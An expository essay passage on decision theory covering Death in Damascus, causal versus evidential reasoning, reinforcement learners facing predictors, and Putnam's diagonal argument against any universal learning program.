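*Dicing with death*, a post on Wolfgang Schwarz's blog named after Ahmed's paper, argues that if deliberation ends in indecision, some mechanism that looks like chance to the agent must turn the indecision into an act. In William Harper's words, the agent "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". A CDT agent may therefore already have the equivalent of a coin and not need to buy one. The outcome depends on what Death can foresee. The post sets the value of death at 0, the value of survival at 10 and the coin's price at d, and at first gives these average scores.

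| Death foresees the coin toss | Death foresees how indecision ends | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5 | 5 − d |
| Yes | No | 5 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 5 − d |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The CDT agent does better in the top two rows, but this is no objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, because in their problem the world is deterministic and Death foresees everything except the special coin. In that case, the EDT agent gets 5 − d and the CDT agent gets nothing.

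For that problem, the post disputes that CDT recommends indecision. Skyrms's models normally score a state of indecision as the weighted average value of the acts it might lead to, which here is 5. But an agent who knows that Death foresees how the indecision will end knows that remaining undecided means dying, so the state should score 0. Going to Aleppo, staying in Damascus and tossing the coin then all look better, but none of them is stable either. For example, by causal reasoning, an agent certain to toss the coin would do slightly better to go straight to Aleppo without paying the fee. So CDT seems to permit none of the options, which the post admits is "a little awkward".

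The post makes this easier to accept by imagining that the agent must give up its arms, rather than a dollar, to toss the coin. An agent confident that it will toss the coin should think Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival and lets the agent keep its arms. The post suggests that people find tossing the coin obviously rational because they assume some option must be rational, and going to either city clearly isn't. It also tentatively proposes a rule that an agent with no stable option takes the least bad unstable one, which here would be tossing the coin. A CDT agent with this rule would pay the dollar, but the rule is not part of CDT, and the post does not settle on it.

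The same argument counts against Joyce's resting point even when nobody is selling a coin. Carl scores each act at $499,500 there, yet he knows that he will die and that his average result will be −$499.50. If he may compare staying undecided with choosing a city outright, indecision looks worse and he leaves the resting point. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, concludes that if Death foresees how indecision ends, no act is ratifiable and no state of indecision is stable. He lists several possible responses without choosing among them: every option is forbidden, decision theory gives no verdict, what the agent may do is indeterminate, or some backup rule applies. He finds a backup rule tempting when Death always foresees the outcome of indecision but foresees straightforward choices only 60 per cent of the time. Choosing either city outright then gives a 40 per cent chance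 of survival, while staying undecided gives none.

A commenter on the post objects that Schwarz creates the problem by treating indecision as something an agent can choose. With indecision listed as a third option, a fixed-point theorem still guarantees an equilibrium, in which the agent gives that option probability zero and each city one half. But an agent that gives each city one half is undecided, so the theory would both require indecision and forbid it. Schwarz agrees that indecision is not a further option, but maintains that it can be the solution to a decision problem, and that any theory offering it as a solution has to take its bad consequences into account.

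One could also read the resting point more modestly, as describing what the agent believes at the end of deliberation and not what it then does. Schwarz is unhappy with this because he wants decision theory to give instructions for building an ideal agent, and a list of final beliefs does not tell the builder which act should follow. For the decision procedures in forms A and B the complaint is decisive, since a program has to return an act. (Causal decision theorists also disagree about the arithmetic. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that a rival account, on which deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision, often depends on miscalculated expected utilities, and he tentatively prefers Joyce's.)

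### Would a realistic predictor stay accurate?

The discussion so far assumes that Death predicts accurately. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, the statistician Radford Neal doubts that a realistic predictor could stay accurate when the agent reasons by CDT in an unstable problem. His example is Newcomb insurance, another problem Ahmed invented. Box B holds $100 or nothing, box A is empty, and after choosing one box or two the agent must bet on whether the predictor foresaw the choice. Betting that she did wins $25 if correct and loses $75 if wrong, while betting that she did not wins $75 if correct and loses $25 if wrong. The predictor is supposed to be right more than 75 per cent of the time, which makes it a good bet that she foresaw the choice.

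If the agent compares complete plans, CDT rules out both plans that bet on the predictor, because each pays $50 less than another plan no matter what she predicted. This leaves the following two plans.

| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet against her | $75 | $75 |
| Take two boxes, bet against her | $175 | −$25 |

An agent who expects to take one box thinks the predictor probably predicted one, and so prefers to take two. If she expects to take two, she prefers to take one for the same reason. This is the same loop as in Death in Damascus, and the two options are equally good when each prediction has probability one half.

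Neal then asks what a person caught in this loop would physically do. He imagines a display showing "1" or "2", a button that switches it, and a timer that makes the displayed number final. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, but the person cannot tell exactly when the time will run out. Each time the current number starts to look worse, the person presses the button. The final number depends on passing thoughts about dinner and fidgeting in an uncomfortable chair, so reasoning causally amounts to randomising mentally, even if the rules forbid tossing a coin.

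If this randomisation is unpredictable, the problem contradicts itself. Let p be the person's probability that she predicted one box and s the probability of ending on one box. When the choice is independent of the prediction, the predictor is right with probability

ps + (1 − p)(1 − s)

At the tie p is one half, so the expression equals one half whatever s is, well short of 75 per cent. Neal concludes that only a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts could do better. He questions whether even that would, because in an unstable deliberation a tiny inaccuracy could grow until it changed the outcome.

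He leaves open whether the argument extends to other unstable problems, including one where the agent may decline an offer. It seems to apply to Death in Damascus if the man can keep changing his mind until the last moment. A Death who relied on people's habits would then catch a wavering CDT agent only about half the time, but would reliably catch anyone known to stay put. The CDT agent would get for free the same chance of escape that Yudkowsky and Soares offer for $1. EDT and FDT agents who knew this would also have reason to waver, so the case would no longer count against CDT.

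Simulation restores Death's accuracy but does not give CDT a stable choice. Neal finds that simulation does give CDT a stable choice in Newcomb insurance if the agent thinks it may be the simulation, because its choice might then cause the prediction. The agent can settle on taking one box and betting on the predictor. In Damascus, the same thought does not stop the agent from going back and forth between staying and fleeing. Suppose the agent is sure that it and its copy will both stay. Fleeing then looks better whether the agent is the simulation or the real one. If it is the simulation, fleeing would send Death to Aleppo while the real agent stayed safely in Damascus. If it is the real agent, fleeing would take it away from Damascus, where Death is already heading.

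Neal's doubts are about human beings. If a predictor can run a deterministic program, as in form A, and knows when the timer will stop, it predicts the program's final choice correctly however much the program wavers. If the stopping time is truly random, the program can use it to randomize its choice without needing a coin.

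## Learning agents in environments that depend on their policy

The agents in Death in Damascus reason from the known rules of their problem, but a learning agent may know only the rewards it has received so far. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries an act, gets a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat acts that have brought high rewards. It can do this without taking a side between causal and evidential decision theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves that a very common kind of reinforcement learner often cannot find out which behaviour is best rewarded, even if it meets the same predictor thousands of times.

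### Rewards that depend on the policy

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. In each state the agent picks an act, and the state and act together fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process*, in which the next state and reward also depend on the agent's policy π, its probability of taking each act in each state. The next state comes from T(s, a, π) and the reward from R(s, a, s′, π), so two agents that take the same act in the same state may get different rewards because one was more likely to take it.

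Their everyday example is a self-driving car. Suppose its maker tests careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers cannot tell which kind of day it is, and careful driving gets better results. If the maker then has all its cars drive carefully, other drivers learn this and cut in front of them, and journeys take much longer than in the test.

Newcomb's problem needs only one state. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. One-boxing pays 10 with probability p and otherwise 0, while two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and otherwise 5. The averages are 10p and 10p + 5, so two-boxing pays 5 more under any given policy. The average reward of the policy itself is

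V(p) = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

which is highest, at 10, for an agent that always takes one box.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, the agent gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. If p is now the probability of staying in Damascus, the policy earns 20p(1 − p) on average. Always staying and always fleeing both earn 0, but an even mixture earns 5, so not every agent loses. The predictor in form A foresees the output of a deterministic program, whereas Death knows the agent's probabilities but not which city it will draw. Bell and colleagues think this setup suits artificial agents, which can act at least pseudorandomly even when others can work out their probabilities from the source code.

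### Why a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy

A *value-based* learner keeps a running estimate Q(a) of the reward that each act brings. In a problem with one state, it updates the estimate after taking act a and receiving reward r:

Q(a) ← (1 − k) × Q(a) + k × r

Here k is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly old rewards lose influence on the estimates. The agent usually takes the act with the highest estimate and occasionally explores another. It keeps an estimate for each act but doesn't record which policy it was following when it received each reward.

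Suppose the agent's policy converges to some limit. The environment's rewards then depend on that limit policy. If the agent keeps exploring and reduces k at a suitable rate, its estimates approach each act's true average reward under that policy. If one act is worse than another by some amount δ, their estimates will eventually differ by at least δ/2. Because the agent becomes greedier over time, its probability of taking the worse act falls to zero. Every act that the limit policy still takes must therefore be a best act, given that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can converge only to policies with this property, which is ratifiability applied to a policy instead of a single choice.

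In Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes 90 per cent of the time finds that taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 14, so it shifts towards two-boxing. At 10 per cent the averages are 1 and 6, and it shifts further. Only two-boxing is ratifiable, so if the learner converges, it ends up two-boxing and earning 5, when always one-boxing would have earned 10. It behaves like a CDT agent although nobody programmed it to reason about causes.

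The gap can be much wider. In another of their examples, the agent chooses between two acts. The second gives a reward of −100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of taking the first, and the first always gives 1 more than the second. The best policy has p = 0.505 and an average reward of about 0.5. The only ratifiable policy always takes the first act and gets a reward of −24.

This result requires continued exploration. A learner that stops trying two-boxing early enough may keep taking one box forever, because it never corrects its estimate for two-boxing. Bell and colleagues show that even this learner must satisfy a weaker condition, which is that all the acts it keeps taking have equal expected reward under its policy. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition automatically, but the 0.505 mixture does not.

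### Learners that never settle

A process is *continuous* if small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the environment's response. Bell and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that every continuous process has at least one ratifiable policy, but a learner may still fail to reach one. In their asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If a is the probability of going to Aleppo, the expected reward is 10 − 5a for Aleppo and 10a for Damascus.

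| Probability of Aleppo | Aleppo pays | Damascus pays | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 9 | 5.85 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The two cities give the same reward only when a is 2/3. That policy is the only ratifiable one and also the best. The rewards push the agent towards Aleppo when a is below 2/3 and away from it when a is above 2/3.

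Whether a learner reaches the 2/3 policy depends on how it turns its estimates into choices. A *softmax* agent takes each act with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the act's estimated value and τ is a temperature that falls over time. At any temperature, it is twice as likely to go to Aleppo as to Damascus if Aleppo's estimate is higher by τ × ln 2. In the simulations, softmax agents reliably found the 2/3 policy when the temperature fell slowly enough.

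An *ε-greedy* agent takes the act with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise explores. As ε shrinks, it cannot keep choosing between two acts in a 2 to 1 ratio. Suppose ε is 0.02, k is 0.1, and the estimates are 5.1 for Aleppo and 5 for Damascus. The agent goes to Aleppo with probability 0.98, so Death is nearly always there too, and an exploratory trip to Damascus has an average reward of 9.8. One such trip raises the Damascus estimate to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9.8 = 5.48. The agent now prefers Damascus, so Death changes his plans, and the next visit to Damascus has an average reward of 0.2. The estimate drops to 0.9 × 5.48 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 4.95, the agent prefers Aleppo again, and the cycle repeats for as long as the agent explores.

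Even if the policy keeps jumping, the share of rounds spent on each act may settle. Bell and colleagues show that if two acts both keep a lasting share as exploration fades to zero, always taking one must pay the same as always taking the other. In the asymmetric problem, always choosing Aleppo pays 5 and always choosing Damascus pays 0, so they cannot both keep a share. If exploration is spread evenly and the shares settle, Aleppo's share approaches 100% and the agent averages about 5 instead of 6.67.

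In the symmetric problem, the reward for always going to the same city is 0 for either city, so the agent can divide its time equally between them. Its average reward is still close to 0, because Death responds to its current policy, not its long-run record. With ε at 0.02, the agent averages 20 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.39 per round, while an agent that tosses a coin every round averages 5.

A softmax agent with a slowly falling temperature can fail too. Bell and colleagues construct a "Repellor Problem" with three acts, whose only ratifiable policy takes each act a third of the time. Close to that policy, whichever act is already slightly more likely tends to earn more reward, so the agent drifts away. They prove that the agent's policy almost surely never converges.

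Bell and colleagues also tested rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. An agent that always plays rock draws every round and earns 0, which is the best possible average. But paper would beat this opponent, so always playing rock is not ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy plays each move equally often, which averages −3. In the simulations, ε-greedy agents cycled between the moves in longer and longer periods. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of agent settles in this game.

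### Scoring policies instead of acts

These failures arise because the learner credits each reward to an act. If it followed each policy for a long stretch and recorded the average reward, it would find that one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier results showing that learners that score policies directly converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider.

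Researchers on "performative" reinforcement learning, in which deploying a policy changes the environment, distinguish the same two targets. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) calls a policy *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the environment that its own deployment produces, which amounts to ratifiability. A policy is *performatively optimal* if it earns the most reward after the environment has responded to it. The usual training method finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, lets the environment change, and repeats. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier work for pursuing stable policies even though they are suboptimal, and looks for an algorithm that reaches the performatively optimal policy.

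When the agent randomises, the best policy also depends on whether the environment responds to the probabilities or to the outcome. Death, for example, may know only the odds of a coin toss, or also how the coin lands. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents that draw a policy at random at the start of each episode, and assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn and not to the mixture.

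### Environments that simulate the agent in other situations

A predictor that has the agent's program can also run it on situations that never occur. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) call an environment *extended* if it can do this and base its observations and rewards on the result. They wanted to measure how well an agent takes its own hypothetical behaviour into account. They argue that such an environment will often seem random to an agent that ignores that behaviour. Their proposed score adds up the agent's total reward in every computable extended environment whose rewards stay within fixed bounds, with more weight on simpler environments. Nobody can compute this score exactly, because the weights depend on the length of the shortest program for each environment.

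In the "Tempting Button" environment, a button is present in a quarter of the rounds. Pushing it gives a reward of 1, and not pushing it gives −1. In the other rounds, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. The environment simulates the agent to see whether it would have pushed a button had there been one, and gives a reward of −1 if so and 1 if not. An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per round, and one that never pushes averages 0.5.

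Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each.

| Agent | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |

All four did worse than an agent that pushes at random half the time, which would average 0. The ratifiability theorem may explain this. With the policy held fixed, pushing a button that is present always earns 2 more reward than not pushing it, so a learner that attributes rewards to individual actions learns to push. But never pushing is the better policy, as one-boxing is in Newcomb's problem.

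Bell and colleagues' processes are roughly the extended environments that vary only the agent's latest observation. Extended environments in general can also simulate what the agent would do after an action it never takes. For example, one agent always takes action a, and another does the same except that it would take action b if it found that it had already taken b. The second agent never takes b, so that situation never arises and the two behave identically in every ordinary environment. An extended environment can simulate each agent in that situation and reward only the first.

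Alexander and colleagues used this to the agent's advantage with a modification called the "reality check". The modified agent checks whether its recorded acts are ones it would have chosen. If not, it repeats its first act from then on. The modification never changes what the agent does in reality, but it makes the agent's simulated behaviour much easier to predict.

Alexander and colleagues tested the modification in an environment that rewards an agent for acting as it would have acted had all its past rewards been zero. A simulated history with zero rewards soon contains acts that the agent would not have chosen, so the simulated copy freezes and repeats one act, which the real agent then only has to learn to repeat. They combined CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole, with this environment and with another that rewards an agent for acting as if it learned half as fast. In ten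 runs of 10,000 episodes each, the modified versions of DQN and PPO did significantly better than the originals in both combinations. The gain depends on the kind of environment, though, and they acknowledge that one could contrive environments that punish an agent for freezing in the simulation. Whether the modification raises the overall score depends on how one measures simplicity.

### An agent that compares policies directly

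In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does assign values to policies. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of decision-making for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. The agent may hold a set of hypotheses without giving them probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under its least favourable hypothesis.

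In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with probability p. A predictor of accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

At α = 1 this equals p, and at α = 0.5 it is one half whatever the policy. The agent gets $10 whenever the predictor predicts one-boxing, plus $1 whenever it takes both boxes, so its average reward is

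11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

The factor 20α − 11 changes sign at α = 0.55. The best policy is to always one-box above that accuracy and to always two-box below it. At α = 0.9, for example, one-boxing averages $9 and two-boxing $2. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent switched policies at α = 0.55, as predicted, and earned the optimal reward on both sides.

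This experiment is more a check that the program works than evidence about learning. Aryal and colleagues give the agent the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and they state that it has nothing to learn. It scores a list of candidate policies and picks the best. Because the environment is fully known, there is only one case to consider, and the worst-case rule contributes little to the result. An EDT agent would also switch at 0.55, so the experiment cannot support their claim that their agent one-boxes for the correct reason and an EDT agent for a different one. They report that the same method finds the optimal policies in both versions of Death in Damascus. The program handles only problems with a single state, finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses, and the experiment in which it does learn has no predictor.

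*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a theory of how such an agent could learn. One of the agent's hypotheses covers every policy that a perfect predictor might have predicted. If the agent's act contradicts the predicted policy, the hypothesis treats that branch as a logical contradiction and assigns it no loss, so the branch never counts as the worst case. The agent must therefore expect the box to be empty if it two-boxes and full if it one-boxes. An agent with this hypothesis has to converge to one-boxing to do well in repeated play.

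This method fails when both boxes are transparent and the predictor predicts what the agent would do if it saw them full. An agent with the right policy may suppose that the predictor expected it to take both boxes. It would then see an empty box, and nothing it did would contradict the supposition, because the full box never appears. So the agent has no reason to prefer the better policy. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, the agent gets chances to contradict the supposition, and over enough episodes the best policy does better than the others.

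### The best policy and the best act

In these models, the environment's response, including the penalty, depends on the policy of whichever agent is playing. Each policy π therefore has a definite average reward V(π), and the best policy maximizes V(π). The best act given the prediction depends on the policy the predictor has read. In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable, but the best policy is to choose each city with equal probability. In form A, all deterministic policies tie for best.

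The guarantee that a best randomised policy exists relies on the average payoff varying continuously with the policy. Suppose Death goes to Damascus if the agent's probability of staying in Damascus is at least one half, and to Aleppo otherwise. Surviving in Damascus is worth 20, surviving in Aleppo 10, and dying 0. An agent that stays with probability 0.49 averages 9.8, and one that stays with probability 0.499 averages 9.98, but at 0.5 Death switches cities and the average drops to 5. Any probability below one half can be improved by moving closer to one half, and any probability of one half or more averages at most 5, so no policy is best.

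A defender of CDT can accept all these theorems. The learner that ends up two-boxing earns less than it would with a one-boxing policy, but once the prediction is fixed, switching to one-boxing would not earn it more. Philosophers still disagree about whether rationality requires ratifiability. Form B doesn't raise this difficulty for learners other than D, because they can find the winning act by trial and error.

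## Putnam's sequence: data that contradict a forecasting program

Forecasting gives the simplest tailored problem because the environment can be a fixed sequence of 0s and 1s that does not react to the forecaster. The forecaster predicts each bit before it appears. Suppose program M forecasts whichever bit has appeared more often so far, or 0 if there is a tie. To build a sequence that contradicts M, someone runs M on the bits written so far, writes down the opposite of its forecast, and repeats.

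| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M's forecast | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Actual bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

M is wrong all ten times and will go on being wrong. After an even number of bits there is a tie, so M forecasts 0 and the next bit is 1. After an odd number, the 1s lead by one, so M forecasts 1 and the next bit is 0. A program that prints 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on without reading the data is always right.

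M is a reasonable program. If each bit is a toss of a coin that lands 1 nine times in ten, M is soon right about 90 per cent of the time, and nobody can do better. The sequence M fails on is also ordinary. It could be a record of day and night, and it can be described without mentioning M.

### Extending the program

M's author can add the missing pattern. Let M2 forecast 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for as long as the data fit, and switch to M's rule for good at the first mismatch. M2 makes no mistakes on the old sequence. The same construction, applied to M2, now gives

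0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 …

M2 first predicts a 1, but the sequence starts with a 0. M2 then falls back on the majority rule and is wrong at every later step too. Its author can add this sequence as well, but the construction then produces a third sequence.

Adding infinitely many patterns does not help either. Each new program and sequence can be computed from the earlier ones, so a single program can generate the whole list S1, S2, S3 and so on. Let M∞ be a program that, after seeing n bits, checks the first n sequences on this list and forecasts the next bit using the first one that fits the data, or forecasts 0 if none fits. If the data come from S7, for example, M∞ eventually rules out every earlier sequence that differs from S7 and makes no more mistakes. M∞ therefore learns every sequence on the list. But M∞ is also a program, so it has its own contrary sequence, which is not on the list.

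### Putnam's argument against Carnap

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped to define a "degree of confirmation", a number measuring how strongly any body of evidence supports any prediction. In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic*, first published in 1963, Hilary Putnam argued that no such definition could do as well as a reasonably good judge of evidence does without one.

Tom Sterkenburg reconstructs the proof in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018). Putnam set two conditions on a function P that assigns probabilities to the next bit.

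1. If the data follow a computable pattern, P's probability for the next bit of the pattern must eventually rise above one half and stay there.
2. For any computable pattern and any point in the data, one can compute a number of further confirming bits after which P's probability for the next one exceeds one half.

Later expositions usually replace the second condition with the stronger but simpler requirement that P be computable. The proof then constructs a sequence one bit at a time, choosing 0 if P's probability that the next bit is 1 exceeds one half, and 1 otherwise. This sequence is computable, and P never gives its next bit a probability above one half, so P violates the first condition.

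Putnam's own second condition is weaker, and the sequence it allows contradicts P repeatedly but perhaps not at every step. The sequence consists of 0s until P gives another 0 a probability above one half. The second condition guarantees that such a point can be found. The next bit is a 1, followed by 0s until P again gives another 0 a probability above one half, and so on forever. The whole sequence is computable, but P gives every 1 in it a probability below one half.

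Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume that observations are ordered, so the argument did not apply to them. He planned a system for ordered observations, but it would consider only "laws of finite span", under which the probability of the next bit depends on a fixed number of bits just before it. Putnam's example of a pattern that a good method should detect was that the prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that existing inductive methods could establish this law, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods had to be able to as well. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law.

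This disagreement matters because the contradiction disappears if one restricts the patterns enough. A deterministic law of finite span always produces a sequence that eventually repeats. A program can list all such sequences, so a forecaster built like M∞ learns every one of them. The forecaster still has a contrary sequence, but that sequence never settles into repetition, and Carnap did not require a forecaster to learn it.

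### Forecasting with probabilities

A forecaster can hedge by always giving each bit a probability of 50 per cent. For this forecaster, the construction produces 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on, because the probability of a 1 is never more than one half. A common scoring rule gives a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the bit that occurred. On a contrary sequence p is never above one half, so the penalty is at least 1 at every step. A program that prints the sequence has no penalty, so after a thousand bits the forecaster's total is at least 1,000 higher.

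A weaker standard is *calibration*, which the statistician A. P. Dawid studied in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A weather forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which she forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts. A forecaster can be calibrated without noticing even a simple pattern. One who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated on the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ….

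Dawid considered a coherent Bayesian, who starts with one prior probability distribution and revises it only by conditioning on what she observes. He proved that such a forecaster is certain, by the lights of her own prior, that she will turn out to be calibrated. He thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some prior would be calibrated on every sequence whatever. David Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed in a one-page note that none is. Suppose that whenever the prior gives rain a probability of x, the real chance of rain is f(x), where

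f(x) = x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2

f(x) = 1 − x if x is above 1/2

When the forecaster says 30 per cent, it rains on 80 per cent of days, and when she says 80 per cent, it rains on 20 per cent. Since f(x) never equals x, every forecast that she makes infinitely often differs from the observed frequency of rain on the days she makes it. Dawid's theorem still holds, because her prior gives this sort of weather zero probability.

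The jump in f at one half is essential because any continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a point where f(x) = x, and a forecaster who always announced that x would be calibrated. The jump serves the same purpose as the threshold in the version of Death in Damascus that has no best policy.

Oakes does not require the prior to be computable. If it is computable, Putnam's construction gives a stronger result without using chance. In his sequence, it rains on every day when the forecast is 50 per cent or less and on no other day, so the observed frequencies are always 1 or 0. Sterkenburg quotes the conclusion of Dawid's comment on Oakes's note, "The impossibility of inductive inference", that "there is no universal algorithm".

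In Oakes's example, the weather depends on the forecasts made from one particular prior. A second forecaster who computes the forecast x from that prior and announces f(x) instead is calibrated in the same weather, just as the rival R in form B wins by running D.

### How complicated the contrary sequence has to be

Shane Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the contrary sequences need not be very complicated, which matters because one could ignore them if they all were. He measures the complexity of a sequence by the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and the complexity of a predictor by the length of the shortest program that computes its predictions. His predictors are deterministic programs with unlimited time and memory that predict the next bit after any finite string. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it makes only finitely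 many mistakes on it.

Legg shows that for every predictor there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step and whose complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant. The proof uses the same construction as for M. The program that prints the sequence consists of the shortest version of the predictor plus a few fixed instructions to run it and output the opposite of each prediction. Every computable sequence also has a predictor that is always right and at most a constant more complex than the sequence, because the predictor can generate the sequence and read off the next bit.

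A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more itself. Otherwise its own contrary sequence would have a complexity below n and would be among the sequences the predictor must learn. Legg also shows that this bound is nearly the best possible, because for every n, some predictor with a complexity of n plus a term of order log n learns every sequence of complexity up to n.

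That predictor needs one number, h, which counts the programs of length n or less that print bits forever. After k bits of data, it runs all programs of length n or less in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then finds one whose first k bits match the data and forecasts its next bit. For large enough k, only the h programs that never stop printing can print k + 1 bits, so one of them is generating the data. Such an h exists for every n, but no program can compute it from n. If one could, the predictor would need only n, which takes roughly log n bits to write down, and would violate the lower bound for large n.

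Every program fails on some sequence, but no single computable sequence makes every program fail. It is trivial that a given program fails on a sequence made by reversing its own forecasts. Legg's bound is a more substantial result, because it rules out any short program that learns all moderately complex patterns. A simple program can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always forecasts 0 learns any sequence that ends in 0s forever, however complex its opening bits are.

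A forecaster that randomises its predictions can get about half of them right. Legg notes that one can simulate a probabilistic predictor, estimate how likely it is to predict 0 or 1 as the next bit, and write the less likely one. On that sequence the predictor does no better, or hardly better, than guessing by coin toss.

### From forecasting to acting

An agent that acts has an extra difficulty, because it sees only the rewards for the actions it took. In their paper, Lattimore and Hutter prove several results about how well an agent can do in the long run. One is their theorem about computable policies, whose proof repeats form B at every step. They consider deterministic policies and all deterministic computable environments, with rewards between 0 and 1. A *discount function* sets how much weight the agent gives to the reward at each future step.

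An agent's shortfall at any moment is the difference between the best value it could still achieve from its present history and the value it will get. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this shortfall goes to zero in every environment, and *weakly* so if the average shortfall over time does. Both standards are lenient about inescapable traps, because an agent that enters one can do no better afterwards and so counts as optimal.

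| Discounting | Strongly optimal policy | Weakly optimal, computable | Weakly optimal, computable or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric (weight shrinks by a constant factor each step) | None | None | Exists |
| Step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)) | None | None | None |

No policy is strongly optimal under any computable discount function, and the proof does not use a predictor. Suppose that pressing up always gives a reward of one half and pressing down gives nothing. After some time T, a strongly optimal agent must never press down for a long stretch. Lattimore and Hutter define a second environment that is identical except that, after T, a long enough stretch of pressing down unlocks a reward of 1 for every later press of down. The agent never presses down long enough to discover this, so it continues to earn at most one half when a policy worth at least three quarters was available. The second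 environment's definition contains the number T but not the agent's program, so the environment is computable even if the policy is not.

With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), the agent looks further ahead as it ages. At step t, about half the weight lies in the next t steps. To test for hidden rewards, the agent has to explore for stretches as long as its whole past, and repeating these tests lowers its average reward. These losses come from exploring. Only the middle column of the table depends on an environment that runs the agent's program.

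*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents a policy whose value approaches the best possible with probability 1 in all computable probabilistic environments, provided the agent looks only a bounded distance ahead. The agent decides at random whether to explore, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. The 2011 theorem does not cover such randomized policies.

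Lattimore and Hutter say their proof also leaves open whether a computable policy with access to random bits could be weakly optimal. Legg's treatment of probabilistic predictors seems to rule this out. The environment can estimate the policy's probabilities and give a reward of 1 only for the action the policy is less likely to take. The policy then averages about one half at best, while a reward of 1 is always available. If this is right, no computable policy has the guarantee that Cohen and colleagues prove, even with access to random bits.

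### What Putnam's argument rules out

Putnam believed that Carnap's approach had a defect that other methods lacked. He favoured the hypothetico-deductive method, in which scientists propose hypotheses over time and predict with the earliest one that still fits the data. If the data follow a computable pattern and someone eventually proposes it, the scientists will at some point adopt it and never abandon it.

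Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, argues that this comparison is unfair. M∞ is a hypothetico-deductive method that takes its hypotheses from the list S1, S2, S3 and so on, and it has a contrary sequence like any other program. No program can supply hypotheses that cover every computable pattern. Putnam treats the source of hypotheses as outside the method, perhaps the creativity of scientists, but then a follower of Carnap may ask for the same outside help.

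Sterkenburg therefore distinguishes a particular method from an *architecture*, a recipe for building methods. The hypothetico-deductive and Bayesian architectures are both universal in the sense that, for each computable pattern, some computable method built on the architecture learns it, though no single computable method learns them all. So Putnam's proof gives no reason to prefer one architecture to the other, but it does refute the claim that a single program can learn every computable pattern.

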